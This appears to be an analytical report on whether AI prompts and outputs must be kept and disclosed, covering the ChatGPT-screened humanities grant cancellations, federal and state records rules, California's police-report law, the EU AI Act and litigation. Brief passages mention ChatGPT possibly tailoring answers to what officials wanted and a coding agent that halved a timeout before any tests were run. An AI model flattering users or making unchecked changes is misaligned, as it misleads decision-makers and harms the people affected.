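McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have tailored its answers to what the officials seemed to want. That is possible, but the wording of the prompt probably explains many of the answers, because a lot of history relates at least slightly to some group's identity. The wording can't explain the plastics answer. Rerunning the descriptions with a definition of DEI in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations, if the same model is still available.

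The plaintiffs learned about this slowly:

| Evidence | What it added |
|---|---|
| Cancellation letters, April 2025 | The grants no longer fitted the agency's priorities, and the president's agenda required the money elsewhere |
| First administrative record, 27 documents | The Endowment's own papers, with nothing on the selection criteria or on AI |
| About 3,700 more documents, January 2026 | Keyword searches, the use of ChatGPT, and the involvement of people outside the Endowment |
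| Testimony | The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, hadn't known about ChatGPT; DOGE staff had drafted the letters and typed his signature |

The letter that McMahon quotes doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. It had McDonald's name at the bottom but wasn't his own account of his reasons. He had asked Fox to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, while accepting that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

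According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon ruled in December 2025 that the first record was incomplete. It was very thin for 1,400 cancellations and lacked a shared spreadsheet that the agencies had used for the review. McDonald's own sworn statements also showed that DOGE had played a large part. Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered a search of the files of every agency and person involved, including messages on any app, and required four officials to testify.

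As in the census case, the government's own statements revealed the gap. More careful officials would have left less evidence, so we can't infer from these two cases how often an official record hides the real reason.

The extra evidence affected the result. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had it, McMahon thought they were likely to win on free speech but not on their claim that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. They eventually won on both. Emails and testimony about who made the decisions mattered more to the authority claim than anything ChatGPT wrote. The plaintiffs also won a new claim of unlawful discrimination, based partly on the keyword searches and the use of AI.

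The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reports that McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". McMahon must be right on this point, because otherwise an agency could avoid responsibility for any decision by asking a chatbot first.

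McMahon decided the case on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority, and declined to decide the APA claims. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that using ChatGPT, or relying on reasons it wrote, makes a decision arbitrary. The government appealed in July 2026.

### Whether prompts and outputs belong in the record

The administrative record should contain everything the decision-makers considered, "directly or indirectly". ChatGPT's answers about the grants clearly qualify, because Fox put them into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel. The prompt should qualify too, because a column of yeses means little unless the reader knows that the question was whether a project related "at all" to DEI. McMahon listed the use of AI tools among the things missing from the first record.

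Another judge had already ruled the same way in June 2025, in a case about cancelled medical research grants. *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (Young, 2025) granted the part of the plaintiffs' request that concerned AI use, and Young made the same order in a related case brought by states. Each order deals with AI in three words and gives no reasons, so other judges may not find them very persuasive.

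The main objection to disclosing the papers behind a decision is that officials need to be able to discuss it frankly before they make it. Alan Greenspan had a similar worry about publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that privileged papers of this kind aren't normally part of the administrative record. An official who tries out arguments on a chatbot could say that the chat is like a conversation with a colleague.

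In the humanities case, the government withheld 96 documents, claiming they were legal advice or internal deliberation. McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, rejected every claim. No lawyer was involved in 36 of the documents, which were mostly about sorting grants and coordinating between agencies. In one, the Endowment's leaders told DOGE they had reviewed grants by category and hadn't analysed some of them individually.

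Whether a chat belongs in the record should depend on what it was for. If an official asks a chatbot the same question about hundreds of grants, the question works as a rule for selecting them and belongs in the record with its answers. Young's order offers some support, since it made the government add its termination forms to the record on the ground that "guidance" is not "deliberation". A chat in which an official tests a half-formed idea is closer to deliberation, and a court might reasonably protect it unless there was evidence of bad faith. Many sessions will contain both, and judges will have to separate them.

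### Whether an AI-written justification is the agency's reason

Staff and lawyers usually draft the reasons for a senior official's decision, the official signs them, and courts treat them as the agency's own. If an official makes a decision, has an AI write up the reasons and checks that they are right, courts should treat those reasons the same way. No US court seems to have ruled on this yet.

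The case is harder when an official gets the decision from the AI as well. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, the law professor Coglianese gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked where the US should set its limit for ozone in the air. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60, and offered reasons. Coglianese argues that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't lawfully rely on that answer alone. The agency would still have to review the health evidence, compare other limits and explain its choice, much as it does now.

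He doesn't think the law forbids AI from shaping decisions. An agency may use a tool if it can show that the tool does a repeated task better than people, and refusing to use it might even be arbitrary. But nobody can test a chatbot's advice on the ozone limit by counting how often it has been right, because the agency sets only one national limit per pollutant.

Labelling more than a thousand grants is a repeated task, so DOGE could have tested ChatGPT by having specialists label a sample. It could also have compared ChatGPT's answers with the labels from the Endowment's staff, who had already marked these grants as unrelated to DEI. Every yes from ChatGPT contradicted the staff. A careful official would have checked a few dozen of those disagreements before cancelling any grants, and would soon have found a case like the plastics project.

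Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, would require agencies to explain how they chose a model, what they asked it, how they checked its answers and why they trust those answers. Courts already expect something similar when an agency relies on a mathematical model. An official who simply approves the output also risks having a court find the stated reason contrived, as happened in the census case. Ascher and Lewis give the example of a DOGE proposal that gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written plan to repeal a regulation.

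This standard is reasonable but would be hard to enforce. Under *Morgan*, courts don't normally ask how long an official spent reading, and few agencies will write down that 12 minutes is enough. Requiring disclosure of the prompts and the checks would work better, because a judge could compare the explanation with documents without asking what the official was thinking.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* warns that the reason an AI gives may not be what produced its answer, so an agency could unknowingly rely on a factor that Congress never allowed, such as race. Courts can't directly observe officials' reasoning either. They check procedures instead, with some help from oaths of office, whistleblower protections and freedom-of-information laws. The article argues that these safeguards don't carry over to an AI.

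That worry is strongest when the official has no reason except the AI's answer. If the official has checked the AI's argument against the evidence and accepts it, a court can judge the argument on its merits, whatever went on inside the model. But a hidden bias could affect which options the AI put forward, and reading its argument wouldn't reveal that.

AI also makes it easier to invent a reason after the decision. Ross's staff spent months looking for an agency that would ask for the citizenship question, and they left behind thousands of pages. An official today could ask a chatbot for the most defensible justification and get one within a minute. The only evidence that the reason came after the decision might be a single prompt, and a court can order the agency to produce it only if someone has kept it.

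## What the rules require to be kept, and what keeping it costs

Whether anyone has to keep a prompt depends on who typed it and how they used the answer. A US federal official may be free to delete it, while a California police department has to keep the draft an AI wrote for one of its officers. Lawmakers have mostly required people to keep particular documents, such as that draft, rather than whole sessions.

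### The US National Archives memo

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions and forbids them to destroy records without the National Archives' approval. The National Archives' memo of 21 August, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), explains how these rules apply to AI.

Using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Material must meet both parts of the definition in the Federal Records Act. Someone at the agency must have made or received it in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have good reason to, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information in it. An employee's work prompts will usually meet the first part, but the AI's answers may not. If an answer exists only on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT, and nobody has saved it for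 official use, the agency hasn't necessarily received it.

The memo gives agencies six factors to consider:

- Did the agency use the material for official business?
- Did anyone rely on it to make a decision?
- Did anyone share it?
- Did it become part of the agency's own systems?
- Did the agency control it?
- Does the agency need it for business or legal reasons?

The memo doesn't explain how to weigh these, but it gives two examples. In one, an employee asks an AI some early questions for a policy paper and leaves its history switched on in case she needs the answers again. She then changes topic and never uses, shares or saves them, so they are probably not records. In the other, an agency logs everything its employees do with its AI platform. The log isn't a record merely because it exists, but any part the security department saves to investigate an employee becomes one.

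Both are easy cases. A harder one is an official who asks a chatbot which of two rules to adopt, follows its advice and never saves the chat. Because the official relied on the answer to make a decision, the chat seems to be a record. But the memo's list of likely records includes prompts only if someone has saved them in an agency system and then shared them or used them officially, so an agency could read the list as permission not to keep the chat. Under the Act's definition, the agency should ask whether the official ought to have saved it, and the answer is surely yes.

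Even a chat that counts as a record may not be kept for long. Agencies can destroy a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they have finished with it. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency might therefore keep a final report and delete the prompts and drafts behind it. The Archives' schedule for intermediary records has long excluded material needed as evidence of decision-making, but the memo's one-sentence summary of the schedule omits this condition, so an official who reads only the memo could delete that evidence.

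Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies can shield their decisions from oversight by not recording their exchanges with AI. The National Archives bases its position on the old distinction between records and personal working papers. The Act has never covered rough notes that an employee doesn't share or rely on, and the Archives treats an unused chat the same way. It also reminds agencies that they must still document how they make basic policies and allow proper scrutiny by Congress.

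The comparison with rough notes works for the employee who changed topic, but less well when a chatbot recommends something, because rough notes contain the official's own thoughts and such a chat contains advice from outside the agency. If a consultant had sent the same advice in a letter, few people would call it a personal note. The critics' worry is also realistic because each agency decides what counts as a record, and in practice the employee who typed the prompt often decides whether to save the chat.

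Some states emphasize that prompts can be public records. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* says that prompts and answers are public records whenever they meet the state's definition, and that how long to keep them depends on the subject and purpose of the exchange. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* says that North Carolina's usual retention schedules apply to prompts, and that officials may delete public records only as a schedule allows. These rules also depend on definitions, so they may often produce the same result as the federal memo. But officials who have read that prompts can be public records are probably less likely to delete them without checking.

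### California's rule for police reports

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from a camera's audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement and copies the text into the report. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, found that the program then discarded the draft, which made it impossible to tell the officer's words from the AI's. An Axon manager said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

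California's SB 524, now Penal Code section 13663, made it unlawful to rely on that design from January 2026. If AI writes any part of an official report, the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it used. The report must name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat the AI's mistake as something the officer said.

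The public defenders' association sponsored the bill, and associations representing police chiefs and rank-and-file officers opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) illustrates the concern with a medical case in which an AI note-taker described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. The committee also noted that the only randomised trial of AI-written police reports found no measurable saving in officers' time.

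With the draft, an auditor can see how such an error got into a report. Suppose a signed report says a man made a threatening gesture. Draft One doesn't analyse the video, so if the gesture is in the AI's draft, the AI must have inferred it from what people said, and the officer left it in. If it isn't in the draft, the officer probably added it. The auditor can then ask the officer about it and watch the footage, which the audit trail identifies.

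But the law doesn't require the department to keep the prompts or the versions between the first draft and the signed report. If an officer disliked the first draft and generated another, the department would have to keep only the first. The law applies to AI that works from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot.

Axon has since changed the product so that departments can keep the original drafts, according to its *Draft One User Guide*. The setting is off by default so that departments can update their policies first. Another setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the footage. Using it would break the law if the department kept its reports longer than its footage, and Axon tells such departments to leave it off. If a department redacts part of a report to seal it, the system deletes the whole draft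 unless someone has downloaded it.

Other states may require less. EFF reports that Utah requires a notice that AI helped write the report and a signature confirming that the officer checked it. An auditor there would know that AI was involved but would have no right to expect a draft.

### The EU AI Act and financial audits

The EU AI Act takes a different approach and regulates the system instead of the document. Its logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who qualifies for benefits. Three articles divide the work:

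- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system is working.
- **Article 19** requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls.
- **Article 26** requires the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs it controls.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The EU AI Act doesn't list the events to record for most high-risk systems, but systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

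These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The logs could help an auditor establish what a system did, but six months is a short time to keep them, because someone who is refused a job may take that long to find out that an AI was involved. The Act also leaves out many decisions that matter. A council officer who asks a chatbot to compare two junction designs is probably not using a high-risk system, although a program that controls the traffic lights might be one.

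Financial auditors work under stricter rules, which apply whether or not they use AI. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, US audit firms must keep their files for seven years. If an AI picked out the suspicious invoices, the file has to describe the procedure well enough for an outside auditor to follow it, but it needn't contain every prompt. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on how firms should document their AI tools, but the guidance didn't add new requirements.

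| Rule | When it applies | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Archives memo | An agency uses, shares or relies on AI material | Any material that counts as a record | Depends on the type of record; some can go once a later record exists |
| California's SB 524 | AI writes any part of a police report | First AI draft, name of the user, footage used | As long as the report |
| EU AI Act | The system is high-risk | Automatic logs of events | At least six months |
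| PCAOB standard | A firm audits a US public company | Procedures, evidence, conclusions, who did and reviewed the work | Seven years |

The Californian rule is the easiest to enforce, because an officer doesn't have to judge whether the draft was important. None of the four rules would require the payments company in the constructed case to keep the retry transcript, so the company would have to decide that it was worth keeping.

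### How governments answer requests for chatbot logs

Requests for officials' AI chats have had mixed results. The Texas Department of Transportation handed over many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition. Records from two cities in Washington state revealed alleged bid-rigging as well as routine letter-writing. But the US housing department refused a request for the prompts behind its policies, citing an exemption for internal deliberation. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for withholding its mayor's chats, and added that they were work prepared for an elected official.

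The request that the housing department refused came from Democracy Forward, a legal campaign group that has asked federal agencies for their prompts, answers and AI-written recommendations. The Department of Veterans Affairs did release records, which confirmed that it had used AI in repealing guidance documents. Local governments are also receiving requests. Choi (2026) describes one to a Californian city for its "generative AI records" and advises public bodies to prepare for more.

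Officials may want to write candidly to a chatbot, even though critics of these refusals are right that the chatbot itself has no need of candour. As in court, the decision to refuse should depend on whether the chat explored an idea or supplied a rule that the agency then applied.

The most prominent dispute is about President Trump's chats with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. In December 2025 he met Musk in the Oval Office and reportedly spent hours asking Grok questions. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok suggested that many would celebrate. He ordered Maduro's capture a few weeks later. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the decision.

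In October 2026 two senior members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump demanding that he preserve Grok AI chats. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, notes that they also asked for a briefing by 11 November. The letter, published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), relies on the Presidential Records Act, which covers documents that the president and White House advisers create or receive in activities related to their official duties. This definition is wider than the one for agencies, which also requires that a document be worth preserving. If the reports are accurate, the Act seems to cover Trump's question about Maduro.

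An administration official replied that the White House keeps all the records the law requires, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Reports Democrats Demand Trump Preserve AI Chats* (2026). This offers limited assurance because the administration disputes what the law requires. Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026) reports that the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional in April. The White House then told staff that they had to keep text messages only if these were the "sole record of official decision-making". In May a judge ordered officials to follow the Act while a lawsuit continues, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, one of the groups that sued. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that appeal judges have since questioned the administration's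 lawyer closely about its position.

The chats would show exactly what Trump asked and whether he phrased the question neutrally. They probably wouldn't show whether he had already made up his mind, but historians and investigators can't begin to consider that without them.

### Private information in the logs

An AI agent's log contains a copy of much of what the agent opens. In the retry case, the settings file at entry 9 could easily have included a database password, and a carelessly written query at entry 17 could have returned customers' names along with the totals. Anyone who later got access to the transcript could then read them. Officials' chats may also contain details of a resident's illness or a colleague's disciplinary record.

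The easiest protection is to keep such material out of the session. A team can store passwords where the agent can't read them and write queries that return totals instead of individual customers. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) also tells personnel to minimise the data they collect and to write prompts that don't disclose sensitive information. Software can scan each log for passwords and card numbers before saving it, but it is worse at spotting sentences that identify someone, so the company should still restrict who can open the archive.

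Redacting a log makes it harder to prove that nobody has tampered with it. If the company computes one hash for the whole file, the file will no longer match that hash after a single name is deleted. The company can avoid this by computing a separate hash for each entry and signing the list of hashes. An auditor can then confirm that the remaining entries are original and see where the company has removed one, although not what was in it.

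European data-protection law also lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. A possible future audit is a weak reason for keeping every employee's chats for ten years. A company could more easily justify a long period for transcripts linked to important decisions, and delete the rest after a few months.

Publishing old chats takes a lot of work because somebody has to check them for private information. At ten minutes a session, checking Kingsland's 1,974 sessions would take 329 hours, or about eight working weeks. A city that marked sensitive chats when its staff created them would have much less to check.

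### Lawsuits and privilege

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including prompts. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, warns companies that their staff are creating a new kind of evidence outside the legal department's control. In the retry case, a customer who sued over double charges would ask for the transcript, which would show that the agent had halved the timeout and that nobody ran the tests.

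Prosecutors also use chats. According to a lawyers' briefing on Mondaq, they treat prompts much like Google searches and have already obtained them in cases ranging from fraud to arson.

A chat about legal advice may be exempt from disclosure, but judges are still working out when. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, couldn't keep prosecutors from using documents he had created with Claude, because Claude isn't a lawyer, its terms didn't promise confidentiality, and no lawyer had told him to use it. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT sessions of a woman who was representing herself, because she had used them to prepare her case and typing into ChatGPT didn't amount to showing her work to her opponent. The rulings differ partly because she was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner wasn't.

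Tsao (2026), a litigator at the law firm Covington, advises companies to assume that their employees' prompts could be open to disclosure and to treat prompts about litigation as confidential. Employees with a legal question should therefore ask the company's lawyers before asking a chatbot, and use a separate workspace if the lawyers want to use AI.

Companies can also limit their exposure by deleting routine logs on a fixed schedule, which is easier to defend than a manager's decision to delete one awkward session. They have to suspend the deletions once they can foresee a lawsuit, because a court may punish a company that destroys relevant evidence after that point.

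A company that deleted the retry transcript would lose its best means of finding the cause of the double charges, and of proving that it had checked the September data and hadn't picked a number at random. The charges would still be on customers' bank statements. Some companies will nevertheless conclude that it is safer to keep nothing, and Axon's remark about disclosure headaches suggests that this motive has already shaped at least one product.

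### Storage and the vendor's settings

Storing text is cheap. A coding log of 54,000 tokens, the average in Sun and colleagues' tests, takes up about 0.2 megabytes. If 1,000 engineers each ran ten such sessions a day for 250 working days, their logs would fill about 500 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $10 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Adding a dozen one-megabyte screenshots to each session would raise the bill to around $600 a month.

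Reading the logs costs far more. At a dollar per million tokens, an AI monitor would cost about five cents per transcript, or $135,000 for the year's 2.5 million sessions. A company could instead have the monitor read every transcript linked to an important decision and a random sample of the others.

Storage is a bigger problem when someone else controls it. In 2024 a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC looked at the terms under which the US Department of Homeland Security used OpenAI's products. The terms referred to OpenAI's own storage processes, and she questioned whether the department could search its records when someone requested them. EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024) reproduces her comments.

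When a journalist asked the police department in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with Axon's Draft One, the department struggled to find them because the software had no filter for AI-written reports. Axon told the department to go through each officer's activity log, then mentioned that it tracked these reports internally and exported the list, according to emails that EFF obtained. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, closed a similar request because they couldn't search for the reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 with a keyword search because it required officers to mention Draft One in each report.

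A court may also require a vendor to keep chats that its customers want to delete. In May 2025 the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The order lasted until late September. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, so whether an organisation's chats were covered depended on which contract it had chosen.

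An organisation that wants to depend less on a vendor can copy each session to its own storage automatically, as the Idaho researchers recommend for coding logs. The contract should say how long the vendor keeps data, who can change the settings, and in what format the organisation can export its sessions. Before signing, the organisation should also test the export on a few old decisions and check that it includes the prompts, the AI's replies and the action log.
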